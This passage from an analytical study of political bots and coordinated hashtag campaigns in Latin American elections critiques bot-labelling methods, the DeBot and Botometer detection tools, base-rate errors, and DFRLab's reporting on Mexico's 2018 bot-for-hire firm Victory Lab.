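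Two of Puyosa's results do not fit the contrast well. The 45 profiles in #LassoPrivatizador had few links outside their own cluster, so the most convincing botnet on the government's side was also rather detached. #LeninEsViolencia was fragmented, yet it had more than 1,000 users within 15 minutes, as many as any hashtag in the study. Of the three hashtags against Moreno's side, it is the only one she attributes mainly to automated accounts. If she is right, a detached botnet was able to make a hashtag trend.

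There is also a simpler explanation for the dense networks on the government's side. Alianza País had been in power for ten years, and its officials and local leaders had worked together for much of that time, so they would probably have reposted one another constantly even without bots. Lasso's supporters came from an alliance of parties, joined by voters whose only common aim was to remove the government, so their links were likely to be looser.

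The networks don't show who ran the accounts or who paid for them. Puyosa relies on press reports, including the MilHojas investigation, about the government's digital agencies for that information.

### Accounts in Argentina and Venezuela

Part of the campaign against Lasso came from Argentina. #LassoEsMacri compared him with Mauricio Macri, Argentina's conservative president. The hashtag grew out of a report on Crónica América, a programme on Ecuador's state television presented by Víctor Hugo Morales and the Argentine journalist Cynthia García. Puyosa found a cluster with a high proportion of accounts from abroad, mainly from Argentina and Venezuela. The cluster included fake automated profiles as well as journalists, media organisations and the programme's producers, and she thought it was crucial in keeping the hashtag among the trending topics.

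García was also behind #LassoEsOffshore. In an article published on 16 March in the Argentine newspaper Página/12, García (2017) linked Lasso to 49 offshore companies in Panama, the Cayman Islands and Delaware. El Telégrafo's *Diario argentino califica a Guillermo Lasso como el magnate de las offshore* (2017) repeated her claims in Ecuador, including that his declared fortune had grown from $1 million to $31 million in one year after the country's banking crisis. The same day, with the hashtag already in the top ten, Correa wrote on Twitter that his opponents should have the decency to resign. Puyosa credits García herself with getting the hashtag into the top ten, though Puyosa also identified automated profiles from Argentina and Ecuador in García's cluster. Argentine profiles appeared again in #LassoDeclaraTusBienesOffshore at the end of the month.

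All of this could have happened without a hired botnet. An Argentine journalist has Argentine followers, and Argentines who disliked Macri had their own reasons to share a hashtag that used his name as an insult. The locations are also uncertain, because NodeXL obtains them only when users provide them, and someone in Quito could list their location as Buenos Aires.

The evidence for foreign bots on the opposition's side is thinner. Puyosa concludes that botnets in Argentina and Venezuela helped spread #LeninEsViolencia, but her description of that network covers what the accounts posted about Venezuela, not where they were located. Venezuelans who had moved to Ecuador could have posted the same things. Forelle and colleagues found in 2015 that the most active political bots in Venezuela belonged to the radical opposition, so suitable bots existed, but no evidence links them to the network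 Puyosa describes.

Foreign operations aimed at Ecuador are possible. Primicias' *Segunda vuelta* reports that Facebook announced during the 2021 election that it had removed 390 accounts that had been interfering from Spain and Argentina.

### Identifying bots by eye

Puyosa writes that automated accounts did most of the promotion of all ten hashtags. This claim depends entirely on which accounts she labelled as automated. She mentions several signs of automation, such as a profile that only reposts or never converses, but does not say how many of them an account had to show. She also does not give an error rate or say whether a second person checked the labels.

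Other researchers have also struggled to find a rule for identifying bots. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) concluded that no simple set of rules separates people from bots, after its researchers and four volunteers examined 3,000 Twitter profiles. The researchers gave the annotators examples instead of precise instructions and let them answer "undecided". Puyosa's article has no equivalent category, although she writes more cautiously about some of the CREO accounts, which she says only "seemed" automated.

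Gallwitz and Kreil explain why people who label accounts tend to find too many bots. News reports lead them to expect a large number. They treat weak clues, such as frequent reposting or digits in a username, as signs of software, and they have too narrow an idea of how real people behave on Twitter. As a result, a public collection of known bots included many accounts that were clearly not automated. Elections make such mistakes more likely because committed supporters repost a lot and often have little interest in conversation.

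Annotators can label accounts accurately if someone tests them. In *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), 315 people each labelled 1,000 accounts, plus 20 whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The 300 who got more than 80 percent of the known accounts right averaged 93.75 percent. Agreement among the annotators was only moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

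Even at that accuracy, many of the accounts labelled as bots could be human. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts on a hashtag are bots and that an annotator is right 93.75 percent of the time about bots and humans alike. The annotator will find about 94 of the bots but will also label about 56 humans as bots, so more than a third of the accounts labelled as bots will be human. If half of the accounts were bots, that share would fall to about 6 percent. The reliability of Puyosa's labels therefore depends partly on how common bots were, which she was trying to find out.

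Her findings about people are much more reliable, because the candidates, officials, journalists and satirists in the networks were public figures whose identities readers can check. It is therefore well established that real politicians and activists pushed attack hashtags in this campaign. Twitter provided better evidence about fake accounts on the government's side in 2019, when it suspended 1,019 accounts connected with Alianza País, as reported in Primicias' *#ElGobiernoDeTodos era el hashtag más usado en las cuentas troll suspendidas*. Those accounts promoted Moreno's government after the election, so they do not confirm her labels for March 2017.

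### The hashtags that never trended

Puyosa judges the campaign against Lasso more effective because it placed seven hashtags among the trending topics, while the opposition's placed three. But she did not count how many hashtags each side launched. If the government's side hypothetically launched 70 attack hashtags and the opposition 15, then a tenth of the government's trended and a fifth of the opposition's. If those numbers were reversed, the government's side would have a far higher success rate. Her data cannot rule out either case.

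Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, calls this selecting on the dependent variable, which means including only cases where the outcome to be explained has already happened. Someone who studies only revolutions that took place may find conditions that all of them shared, but cannot tell how often the same conditions occurred without a revolution. Similarly, links between bots and activists may have been common among hashtags that did not trend. To find out, Puyosa would have needed a sample of attack hashtags chosen before anyone knew which would trend.

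The sample also includes only the top attack hashtag of each day, so it omits any opposition hashtag that came second to one from the government's side, even if it was nearly as popular. Puyosa notes that hashtags against Moreno's running mate, Jorge Glas, had trended before the first round but not in the weeks she studied, so the choice of period affected the sample too.

Other measures of success in her data favour the government's side less clearly. Every hashtag except #LassoPrivatizador spent two days in the top ten, whichever side it attacked. The two hashtags with the most users in 15 minutes both attacked Moreno. The study supports the conclusion that more attacks on Lasso's ticket than on Moreno's reached the top of the list in those weeks, but that may be only because the government's side tried more often.

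## Counting bots with detection software

Detection software applies the same rule to every account and can check tens of thousands of them, far more than Puyosa could label by eye in Ecuador. Researchers tried two programs in Ecuador and Mexico. DeBot compares accounts with one another and flags those that post in sync. Botometer, first called BotOrNot, scores each account separately on how closely it resembles known bots.

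### Accounts that post in step

Two people may happen to post in the same second, but they won't keep doing so for hours. A program that sends messages through 50 accounts produces that pattern, give or take a few seconds.

DeBot, developed at the University of New Mexico, detects bots by looking for accounts that post in sync. Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017) explain how it works in *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*. DeBot collects posts that contain chosen keywords from Twitter's live stream and picks out accounts whose posting times are suspiciously similar. It follows everything those accounts post for a few hours, then calculates how closely their posting times match. DeBot reports the accounts that match closely as bots and sorts them into clusters.

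The second step saves computing time. Ten thousand accounts make almost 50 million pairs, too many to compare in detail while posts are still coming in. DeBot therefore uses hashing to quickly group accounts with similar posting patterns, and ignores accounts that resemble no others.

For the final comparison, DeBot turns each account's activity into a sequence of numbers, one for each short interval, and standardises it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary correlation compares the first interval with the first, the second with the second, and so on. It can be written as 1 − d²/2m, where d is the distance between the two sequences and m is their length. A delay of one second can ruin the match, so DeBot uses a "warped" correlation that stretches the sequences to line them up:

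wC(x, y) = 1 − DTW²(x, y) / 2P

DTW (dynamic time warping) is the smallest distance between sequences x and y under any permitted stretching, and P is the number of pairs of intervals in the alignment that gives this distance. A perfect match scores 1.

If one account posts only in second 2 of a six-second period and another only in second 3, their ordinary correlation is −0.2, as if they were unrelated. Stretching aligns the two posts and the silences around them, so the distance is zero and the warped correlation is 1. But with unlimited stretching, any two accounts that each posted once in the middle of the period would also score 1. The method works only if the program limits the stretching and compares accounts that post often.

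Chavoshi and colleagues wrote that they had proved their false positive rate to be almost zero. Their proof is that independent people will hardly ever stay synchronised for hours by chance, but this doesn't rule out accounts that are connected for innocent reasons. If a newspaper sends every headline through five regional accounts, DeBot will classify them as a small botnet. Those accounts are automated, but they are not social bots because they don't pose as people.

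The developers also compared DeBot's results with other evidence. Twitter suspended about 45 percent of a test set of flagged accounts within 12 weeks. BotOrNot, with a cut-off of 50 percent, also classified about 59 percent of them as bots. When two accounts posted in sync, their posts had the same text or the same original author 78 percent of the time. These results make it very likely that DeBot was finding coordinated accounts. But two respected tools gave different results for about four in ten of the accounts, so any total depends heavily on which tool a researcher picks.

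DeBot also misses some bots. It needs at least two accounts, so it cannot detect a bot working alone, and an operator can avoid detection by giving each account a long random delay.

### A score for each account

Researchers at Indiana University built BotOrNot with supervised learning, training it on accounts already labelled as human or bot to learn which features distinguish the two. It uses more than 1,000 features, covering an account's profile, its contacts, the network through which its posts spread, and the posts' timing, wording and emotional tone. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort accounts through a series of yes-or-no tests. The more trees classify an account as a bot, the closer its score is to 1.

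*On the influence of social bots in online protests* (Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) cites an accuracy of 94 percent for BotOrNot, measured by the "area under the curve". This means that a bot picked at random from the labelled collection will score higher than a randomly picked human 94 times out of 100. A later version reached 99 percent, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both figures measure how well the tool ranks accounts, not how many humans will score above the cut-off, most commonly 0.5.

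Botometer judged an account by its recent posts, so a score obtained a year after an election reflected the account's later activity. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) points out that BotometerLite, a simpler version, needs only one post, so it works on old data.

Outside the laboratory, the results were much worse. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as bots because of their Botometer scores. Most plainly belonged to people, and they found no social bots. They judged by eye and may have missed some well-disguised bots, but if even a quarter of the accounts had been automated, some would surely have been obvious. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) had already found the scores imprecise, especially for accounts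 that didn't post in English. The scores also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and as human the next.

### When humans outnumber bots among the flagged accounts

As with labels assigned by eye, even a good tool flags many humans when bots are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a tool catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of humans. It will flag 4,500 of the 5,000 bots and 4,750 of the 95,000 humans. More than half of the flagged accounts will be human, and the estimated share of bots will be 9.25 percent, nearly double the true figure.

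The same tool gives very different results as the true share of bots changes:

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Humans among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 18% |

A researcher who knows the tool's error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

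In the example, the corrected share of bots is (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5 percent. The correction estimates the number of bots but doesn't identify them, so it can't fix an analysis of what the bots wrote or whom they supported.

The formula also requires error rates for the population being studied. Mendoza, Providel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network* that many of the tools used on Spanish accounts rely on English-language models and have not been tested in Spanish. A researcher in Mexico or Colombia could run the software but had no reliable false positive rate to put into the formula.

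### DeBot in Ecuador, January to April 2017

Language was less of a problem for DeBot, which compares posting times. Riofrio and colleagues ran it throughout Ecuador's 2017 presidential campaign. In the conference version of their study, *Presidential Elections in Ecuador* (2019), they say they preferred it to Botometer because it worked in real time and could filter accounts by topic. They also had access to its source code and could add their own features.

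In November and December 2016, the researchers gathered hundreds of trending topics and common political terms, including the names of parties, scandals and possible candidates. An Ecuadorian with a good knowledge of politics checked the list, and the team added new topics as the campaign went on. DeBot monitored posts containing these terms every day until the end of April and collected 32,672 bots.

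The number is hard to interpret because the team does not report how many accounts DeBot examined. It would be about 2.7 or 1.6 percent of Ecuador's Twitter users, based on the two estimates of 1.2 million and 2 million. But a keyword search brings in posts from any country. If the keyword list contained "Lenin" without a surname, the search would have caught posts about the Russian revolutionary in the centenary year of his revolution. DeBot can also detect the same account on several dates, and the total may count such an account more than once.

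The number of bots found is another reason to suspect that many of the accounts were foreign. The total works out at roughly 270 a day, nearly a fifth of the 1,500 or so new bots that DeBot's general service was adding each day from trending topics around the world. Ecuador had a much smaller share of the world's Twitter users. However, a search aimed at one subject should find more bots on that subject than a general search would, and this may fully explain the high number. A breakdown by location would have helped to settle the question.

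According to Riofrio and colleagues, the bots were more active in business hours and increased their activity as the election days approached. The activity in business hours could come from a hired agency, but also from ministries and newspapers, which publish in those hours and automate some of their posts. Ordinary users also write more about politics near an election, and DeBot finds more bots when more accounts use the keywords it tracks. Without the same activity curves for human accounts, the two patterns are little evidence of who ran the bots.

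The team found that almost 46 percent of the bots supported Moreno, and that Lasso received nearly one hostile post for every favourable one. To get these figures, they ranked the words that the bots used most often, and their expert marked each word as for or against a candidate. They then grouped the bots' posts by these words. It is therefore unclear whether the 46 percent is a share of accounts, as the team writes, or of posts, as their chart shows. The two shares could be quite different if a few accounts posted far more than the rest.

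Keywords are also a crude measure of opinion, since counting them would misclassify the Lasso supporters who answered #LassoPrivatizador. The study does not give the share of human posts that favoured Moreno. He won 39 percent of the first-round vote, so a large share of favourable posts would not be surprising in either group.

The study does establish that a substantial number of synchronised accounts posted about the election and that they did not all favour one candidate. This is useful support for Puyosa's conclusion that both camps had bots, because the method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a profile, but it doesn't confirm her labels for particular accounts.

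### Moreno's 122,000 new followers

The same team recorded the followers of more than 100 political accounts in January 2017, on 18 February (the day before the first round), and at the end of April. Moreno's account grew from 4,462 followers to 126,791 between January and 18 February.

| Account | January 2017 | 18 February 2017 | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenín Moreno | 4,462 | 126,791 | 122,329 | 2,742% |
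| Rafael Correa (not a candidate) | 2,877,737 | 3,002,662 | 124,925 | 4.3% |
| Cynthia Viteri | 99,669 | 117,634 | 17,965 | 18.0% |
| Guillermo Lasso | 244,990 | 259,444 | 14,454 | 5.9% |
| Paco Moncayo | 10,352 | 22,988 | 12,636 | 122% |
| Dalo Bucaram | 324,443 | 330,189 | 5,746 | 1.8% |

The 2,742 percent rise in Moreno's followers in a month is so high mainly because he started with almost none, though it looks as if he bought them. He had fewer followers than many local journalists and, as the governing party's presidential candidate, was bound to gain a great many once the campaign began. Lasso had run for president in 2013, so people who wanted to follow him had had years to do it. Moncayo, who also started with a small account, more than doubled his following. Moreno gained about ten times as many followers as Moncayo and won about six times as many votes. The governing party's publicity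 could easily account for that difference.

Correa's audience alone could have supplied the increase. If one in 24 of his followers had also followed Moreno, that would have been enough.

Riofrio and colleagues were most concerned about followers with new accounts. They plotted when the candidates' new followers had joined Twitter and found a growing number of recent accounts as the campaign went on. But the scale of their chart for Moreno, Lasso and Viteri stops at 12,000 accounts created since October 2016, so at most about a tenth of Moreno's new followers can have been that recent. Correa, who was not running, attracted about five times as many recently created accounts as Moreno. New accounts are weak evidence of fakes, because real people who join Twitter during an election are likely to follow the country's best-known politician.

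Older accounts can be fake too. If Moreno's adviser acquired the tens of thousands of followers and retweets from Devumi during these weeks, those followers could make up a good part of the 122,329. The total is most plausibly a mixture of real and purchased followers, but the proportions can't be determined from the snapshots.

The third snapshot, from April, might have narrowed down the possible explanations, because platforms often remove fake followers and an account that stops buying them stops growing. The team gives no follower figures for April and writes only that the campaign and post-election periods were too close together to show significant differences, but the second gap between snapshots, about ten weeks, was longer than the first.

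### Two protests in Mexico

BotOrNot's best-known use in Mexico was on #YaMeCanse, a protest hashtag that automated accounts flooded in late 2014. When the protesters moved to #YaMeCanse2, the accounts flooded that too, and the protesters kept switching hashtags until they reached #YaMeCanse25.

Suárez-Serrato and colleagues, two of whom had helped build BotOrNot, examined 152,757 posts that activists had saved from the first five hashtags and scored 28,159 accounts. Accounts were counted separately for each hashtag, so a protester who used more than one was probably counted more than once. Based on the timing of their posts, 4 to 5 percent of the accounts on each hashtag scored above 0.65 and were likely bots.

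The number of accounts flagged depended heavily on which features the classifier used. Among the 14,756 accounts on the first hashtag, the classifier based on timing flagged 610, the one based on contacts 340, and the one based on sentiment 162. The researchers expected the wording and sentiment scores to fail because the developers had trained them on English. They relied instead on the features that don't depend on language, on which one group of accounts scored distinctly higher than the rest.

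They considered their estimates a lower bound because another 10 to 14 percent of the accounts had since been deleted, and many of those were probably bots. This ignores humans wrongly flagged as bots. A tool that wrongly flags 5 percent of humans would produce the same 4 to 5 percent on a hashtag with no bots. The distinct group of high scores makes that unlikely, but the true share of bots could still be lower than the estimate. The protesters' repeated moves are better evidence of a serious flood than the bot count is.

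Velázquez, Yazdani and Suárez-Serrato (2017), in *Socialbots supporting human rights*, found a much higher figure for another subject. In August 2016 Mexico's human rights commission reported that at least 22 civilians had been arbitrarily executed during a raid by the armed forces in Tanhuato, Michoacán. Over the following days the team collected 20,854 posts with the hashtag #Tanhuato from 9,730 accounts. Using BotOrNot, they identified 1,803 of the accounts, or about 18.5 percent, as bots. This share is not representative of Mexican Twitter in general, because the team had followed more than 20 topics that year and picked the one with the most bot activity.

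Most of the supposed bots were spreading the commission's report, and people reposted them. The researchers concluded that social bots could help spread information as well as suppress it. But the flagged accounts that people reposted most were mainly news organisations, including CNN en Español, Newsweek en Español and Animal Político. These accounts may well have posted their headlines automatically, but they are false positives in a count of social bots.

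The researchers also found that bots used less emotional language than humans, and inferred that the bots' purpose was to distribute information without sensationalism. The presence of news outlets suggests a simpler explanation, since headlines about an official report tend to be unemotional whoever posts them.

### Venezuela, Colombia and Chile

Forelle and colleagues used the name of the sending application, rather than a classifier, to arrive at their figure of 2 percent automated reposts in Venezuela. Their abstract gives the figure as "less than 10 percent". The method should produce few false positives, since hardly anyone uses a service built for automation without automating something. However, 43 percent of the most active suspicious accounts that posed as ordinary citizens mainly used TweetDeck, which the researchers had not counted as a bot service. Twitter also released only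 the latest 100 reposts of each message, so if a botnet reposted a popular message within seconds, later reposts by real users could have pushed the botnet's reposts out of the data.

For Colombia's 2014 presidential election, Cerón-Guzmán and León trained their own classifier to find "social spammers". This category overlaps with social bots but is not the same, because a person can post spam by hand and a carefully run bot can avoid looking like a spammer. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with the Ecuadorian or Mexican totals.

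Santana and Huerta Cánepa (2019), in *¿Son bots?*, studied Chile's 2017 presidential election using almost 2 million tweets, 2,927 official Facebook posts by the candidates and 453,668 comments on those posts. They found relatively normal behaviour on Facebook, but on Twitter they found "digital brigades" that tried to create an illusion of grassroots support during the first round. Chileans call a party's street campaigners *brigadistas*, so the term suggests that committed people, and not only software, were behind the astroturfing.

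To address the language problem, Mendoza and colleagues later trained a detector called Botcheck on Spanish-language accounts from TwiBot-20, a large collection of accounts labelled by people. It outperformed competing methods, and they then found evidence of bots in Chile's 2021 presidential election. A tool trained on Spanish is a clear improvement, though any mistakes in the labels carry over to it.

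### Measuring bots on X since 2023

All this research depended on cheap access to Twitter's data. In February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access to its API. The paid plans it introduced that spring included one that allowed 10,000 posts a month for $100 and another that allowed a million for $5,000. On the $100 plan, downloading the posts that Velázquez and colleagues collected on #Tanhuato in three days would have taken more than two months, and searches could only cover the past week. The 2 million tweets from Chile would have cost $10,000 on the larger plan. Botometer also lost the data it needed, and its developers kept it online only as an archive of scores based on posts from before June 2023.

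The older studies have also become harder to check. Twitter's rules generally allowed researchers to share post IDs but not large sets of the posts themselves. Anyone who wants to repeat an analysis must now pay X to retrieve the posts, and cannot retrieve any that have since been deleted.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to give researchers data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing their access. But the law concerns risks within the EU, so a study of an Ecuadorian election would not qualify by itself.

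Language models have made one of the easiest tests for bots, looking for identical wording, less reliable. Identical wording was a common sign of a botnet when DeBot's developers checked their results, but an operator can now cheaply use a model to rewrite one message in a thousand ways, in local slang. Detection tools trained on the text of bot posts from the 2010s are likely to miss these rewritten messages.

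Rewording a message doesn't change when it appears, so timing is still useful. The ID number of every post on X contains the time of posting to the millisecond, so a researcher can compare times from a list of links alone. Operators can add random delays, but these make a hashtag less likely to trend, because trending depends on a sudden burst of posts. Real supporters who answer a call on WhatsApp will also post within the same few minutes, and only repeated matches to within seconds distinguish bots from them well.

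Researchers and journalists can still answer small, well-defined questions in 2026. A newsroom can buy the posts on a single hashtag, record the candidates' follower counts every day, or test whether 50 suspicious accounts keep posting together. Even calculating posts per account, a crude measure that analysts used in Mexico in 2018, requires nearly all the posts on a hashtag. Estimating the share of bots in a national campaign would require far more data than most universities in the region can afford.

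Since November 2025, X profiles have also shown the country or region where an account is based. Earlier researchers lacked this information, which would have helped Puyosa when she tried to trace accounts to Argentina and Venezuela. The label can be wrong, and users can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

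## Hashtag traffic and bots for hire in Mexico's 2018 election

During Mexico's 2018 campaign, the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab used a much cruder measure than DeBot or Botometer. Its analysts looked up a hashtag in Sysomos, a commercial monitoring tool, and divided the number of posts by the number of accounts that posted them. This ratio had ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 in DFRLab's earlier scans of ordinary traffic, so the analysts considered about two posts per account normal and a much higher figure a sign of manipulation.

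### Posts per account

Small hashtags had the most posts per account. #GanaConVictoryLab ("win with Victory Lab"), the motto of a marketing firm, drew over 4,000 posts from 213 accounts, or about 19 each. #LordMadrazos, which also appeared on a Facebook page hostile to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, drew 903 posts from 23 accounts in just over two hours, or 39 each, which is one every three minutes. #AMLOcuras ("AMLO craziness", from López Obrador's initials) drew 1,481 posts from 205 accounts on the day of a presidential debate, or 7.2 each.

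| Hashtag | Date in 2018 | Posts | Accounts | Posts per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #LordMadrazos | 26 May | 903 | 23 | 39.3 |
| #GanaConVictoryLab | 15–16 June | over 4,000 | 213 | about 19 |
| #LastiriSi | 30–31 May | 31,000 | 2,268 | 13.7 |
| #AMLOcuras | 23 April | 1,481 | 205 | 7.2 |
| #ObscuroSecretoDeAMLO | late June | 1,969 | 331 | 5.9 |
| #VotoUtilEsNuevaAlianza | 16 June | 29,418 | 5,442 | 5.4 |
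| #MeadeConNuevaAlianza | 12–14 June | 59,400 | 13,600 | 4.4 |
| #AMLOFest | 27–28 June | 234,000 | 65,900 | 3.6 |

The largest hashtags have the fewest posts per account on average, partly because large numbers of real users dilute a botnet's effect. If the 213 accounts behind #GanaConVictoryLab had posted their 4,000 messages under #AMLOFest instead, the average there would have risen only from 3.55 to 3.60. The test therefore works best on hashtags that few others use.

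Measuring posts per account also fails completely when each bot posts once. Victory Lab once wrote to the taxi company Cabify on Twitter, offering to build a panic button for its app. The message got 356 reposts, and DFRLab found 351 mentions of it within one minute. Twitter later suspended the accounts. This is about as clear a case of automation as any in DFRLab's Mexican reports, but it averages one post per account because an account can repost a message only once. The accounts that faked trends in Turkey would also have passed this test.

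DFRLab did not list the hashtags behind its normal range or say how long those scans lasted. Length matters because someone who posts a hashtag once a day counts as one post per account in a one-day scan and seven in a week-long scan. A result of 39 posts per account in two hours is suspicious whatever the baseline, but 3.6 could simply mean that López Obrador's supporters were excited.

### Carlos Merlo's four million bots

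Carlos Merlo, a 29-year-old whom the press called a king of fake news, owned Victory Lab. In April 2017 he said he controlled 10 million Twitter bots. A year later he told the Spanish newspaper El País he had four million. If about one Mexican in six used Twitter, as the 2019 survey figures suggest, 10 million bots would have equalled nearly half the number of Twitter users in the country.

Merlo repeated the lower number in BuzzFeed News' *Meet The 29-Year-Old Trying To Become The King Of Mexican Fake News*. He said he bought many of the accounts from Russian sellers for 25 cents each, so the whole stock could have cost up to a million dollars. He charged about $10,000 to make a hashtag the top trend in Mexico and said Twitter's promoted trends cost $100,000. According to an earlier interview, his cheapest contract was 49,000 pesos (under $2,500) for six months.

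To show what he could do, he made #GanaConVictoryLab trend while the reporters watched. His staff had written the messages in advance, and software posted them from the accounts. The first posts appeared about six in the evening on 15 June, and by eight the hashtag was the fourth-highest trend in Mexico, ahead of Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup performance that afternoon.

This demonstration is unusually good evidence because the operator was known before anyone analysed the accounts. Puyosa had to guess who was behind the profiles in Ecuador, and Sepúlveda never identified his own. When DFRLab examined the hashtag, it found the 213 accounts, many of which posted the same texts and posted dozens of times each. The analysts concluded that Victory Lab's operations involved a few hundred accounts at most. Merlo may have kept others in reserve that nobody outside the firm has seen.

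DFRLab also thought the wording was too varied for software alone and that some employees were posting by hand. That is plausible, since the firm had the staff to do it, but a long list of prewritten messages would produce the same variety.

Other parts of Merlo's story are just as hard to confirm. He claimed to have 17 offices with 15 to 20 employees each, but the one he showed the reporters was a small, barely furnished apartment where about a dozen people were making memes and scheduling posts. He estimated that his team had produced around a million tweets during the last presidential debate. #MeadeConNuevaAlianza, which trended that night, had 59,400 mentions over three days.

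Some of Victory Lab's apparent popularity seems to have come from abroad. One of its Facebook posts had 3,500 likes but no comments or other reactions, and the likes came from accounts with Asian names, mostly Indian. The likes on another post came from Brazil. On Twitter, many of the firm's 34,000 followers also appeared to be Asian, and some of its reposts came from accounts that promoted unrelated material in several languages. DFRLab concluded that Victory Lab had probably bought this support from commercial suppliers, but noted that a firm might buy likes for itself without buying them for its clients. Still, a firm with millions of working bots would have had little reason to buy reposts.

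Merlo may have misled politicians, among others. BuzzFeed News also raised this possibility and could not verify his reach. He conceded that too few people in Mexico were online for fake news to have a profound political effect. He also complained that government employees paid him late.

Facebook had named Victory Lab in an internal report months before the election, but did not remove the firm's page or Merlo's until the last days before the vote, after official campaigning had ended. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Appears To Have Allowed A Fake News Operation To Publish* also reported that Facebook was funding DFRLab at the time. The Atlantic Council said the company had no influence over the research. Facebook stood to benefit from a finding that Merlo's network was small, but the count of 213 accounts came from Twitter, and hashtags in Ecuador had trended with similarly few users.

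### One set of accounts, several parties

The accounts behind #GanaConVictoryLab had a known operator, so DFRLab could look for them elsewhere. It found them attacking two of the main presidential candidates and promoting candidates from opposing parties.

They used #ConEsosZapatos ("with those shoes") to target López Obrador over a claim that he wore shoes costing 20,000 pesos. The hashtag averaged 12.7 posts per account. One account posted it more than 200 times, after posting the firm's motto more than 200 times. Several of the same accounts pushed the phrase "Anaya se cae" ("Anaya is falling") against Ricardo Anaya of the PAN. That phrase averaged 6.8 posts per account on 1 June and 10.5 on 13 June.

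The positive hashtags were smaller. #TodosConCuitlahuac supported Cuitláhuac García, the candidate for governor of Veracruz from López Obrador's party, Morena. It had only 233 mentions, but two of its most active accounts had also posted #GanaConVictoryLab. The link to the PRI is weaker. One account posted the firm's motto 117 times and #NoMeRajo, the slogan of the PRI's Senate candidate Alejandra del Moral, 32 times. Much of the other traffic on her slogan was genuine, and DFRLab wrote that this overlap alone did not prove a Victory Lab campaign.

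A separate group of accounts also did not stick to one party. In the last week, someone published an anonymous video accusing López Obrador of murdering his brother and his best friend, an accusation DFRLab called inaccurate. Ten accounts produced 62 percent of the posts on #ObscuroSecretoDeAMLO ("AMLO's dark secret"), the hashtag used to promote the video. DFRLab reported that the two most active accounts had earlier promoted candidates of the PAN, the Green Party and the PRI, and it thought they belonged to a network for hire.

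These overlaps are good evidence of commercial work, since a volunteer is unlikely to campaign for three parties at the same time, but they are weaker evidence of who paid. Merlo said that he subcontracted some jobs to groups of young people who sold likes and posts, so other agencies could have used the same accounts. He also said that politicians commonly ordered false attacks on themselves in order to blame their opponents. If that is true, the target of a hashtag may have paid for it. Morena's president, Yeidckol Polevnsky, told BuzzFeed News that neither she nor her team had been in touch with Merlo "that I know".

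### A Senate race, a small party and a closing rally

The accounts behind #LastiriSi, the hashtag for the PRI's Senate candidate in Puebla, worked for only one party. Thirty of the 2,268 accounts produced 24,718 of the 31,000 mentions. Without those 30, the average number of posts per account falls from 13.7 to 2.8, not far above DFRLab's normal range.

Those averages are weak evidence of what the accounts were. DFRLab had better evidence on the 79 accounts that first reposted the candidate's own message. All of them were created on four days in May, gave their location as Puebla and posted only about PRI campaigns, including the one for governor. Party workers could have opened the accounts together and run them by hand, but the matching dates make it very likely that one organiser set them up.

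New Alliance, a small party with roots in the national teachers' union, supported the PRI's presidential candidate, José Antonio Meade. During the last debate, its hashtag #MeadeConNuevaAlianza trended with 4.4 posts per account. Four days later, #VotoUtilEsNuevaAlianza ("the useful vote is New Alliance") had 5.4. About 96 percent of the posts with each hashtag were reposts.

DFRLab then tested whether the same people were behind much of the second hashtag. It searched for two of the party's stock phrases and found 146 accounts that had used both. These accounts, under 3 percent of the total, had produced half of all the posts on the hashtag. Half of the 146 accounts had also heavily promoted Meade's hashtag, and many copied their text from the party's Facebook page.

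The analysts concluded that bots, partly automated accounts and full-time activists had probably all taken part. A party with a union behind it could ask thousands of members to repost its messages, so activists may explain more of this traffic than they would for most small parties. The hashtags were organised whether bots or activists posted them. Whether they were deceptive depends on whether the accounts were run by the people named on them, and posting rates cannot show that.

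Both López Obrador's supporters and his opponents used suspicious accounts on #AMLOFest, the hashtag of his closing rally on 28 June. Accounts using the hashtag averaged 3.6 posts each, about 60 percent above the top of the normal range, though DFRLab's report gives the figure as 30 percent above. The most active account supported López Obrador and stated in its profile that it was not a bot. It had posted 2,548 times in its first week, about 15 times an hour, and used a service for automating posts.

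On the other side, six accounts posted memes against him and linked to the site with the murder accusation. DFRLab noticed them because all six were created within the same four days in December 2011. None had posted more than 36 times since, so they would have lowered the average for the hashtag.

The accusation did not spread far. The video had 13,000 views when DFRLab wrote about it, and #ObscuroSecretoDeAMLO had fewer than 2,000 posts, compared with 234,000 for the rally. López Obrador was already leading most polls by double digits, and experts quoted by The World (2018) thought social media manipulation was unlikely to decide the election.

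### People who post all day

DFRLab often inferred automation from the rate of posting. One account mentioned #MeadeConNuevaAlianza 623 times in under 48 hours, which the analysts described as one post about every five minutes without a break. That rate is an average, so it doesn't show that the account never paused. A person can repost something in a few seconds. At ten seconds each, 623 reposts would take a total of an hour and three-quarters over the two days. The 30 accounts that dominated #LastiriSi averaged 824 mentions each in a little over a day, which at that speed would take less than two and a half hours.

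Researchers at the University of Oxford had faced the same difficulty in the 2016 American election. They classed an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with election hashtags. According to Motherboard, they conceded that extremely active people might also post that often, especially by reposting. Fifty posts in a 16-hour day is about one every 19 minutes.

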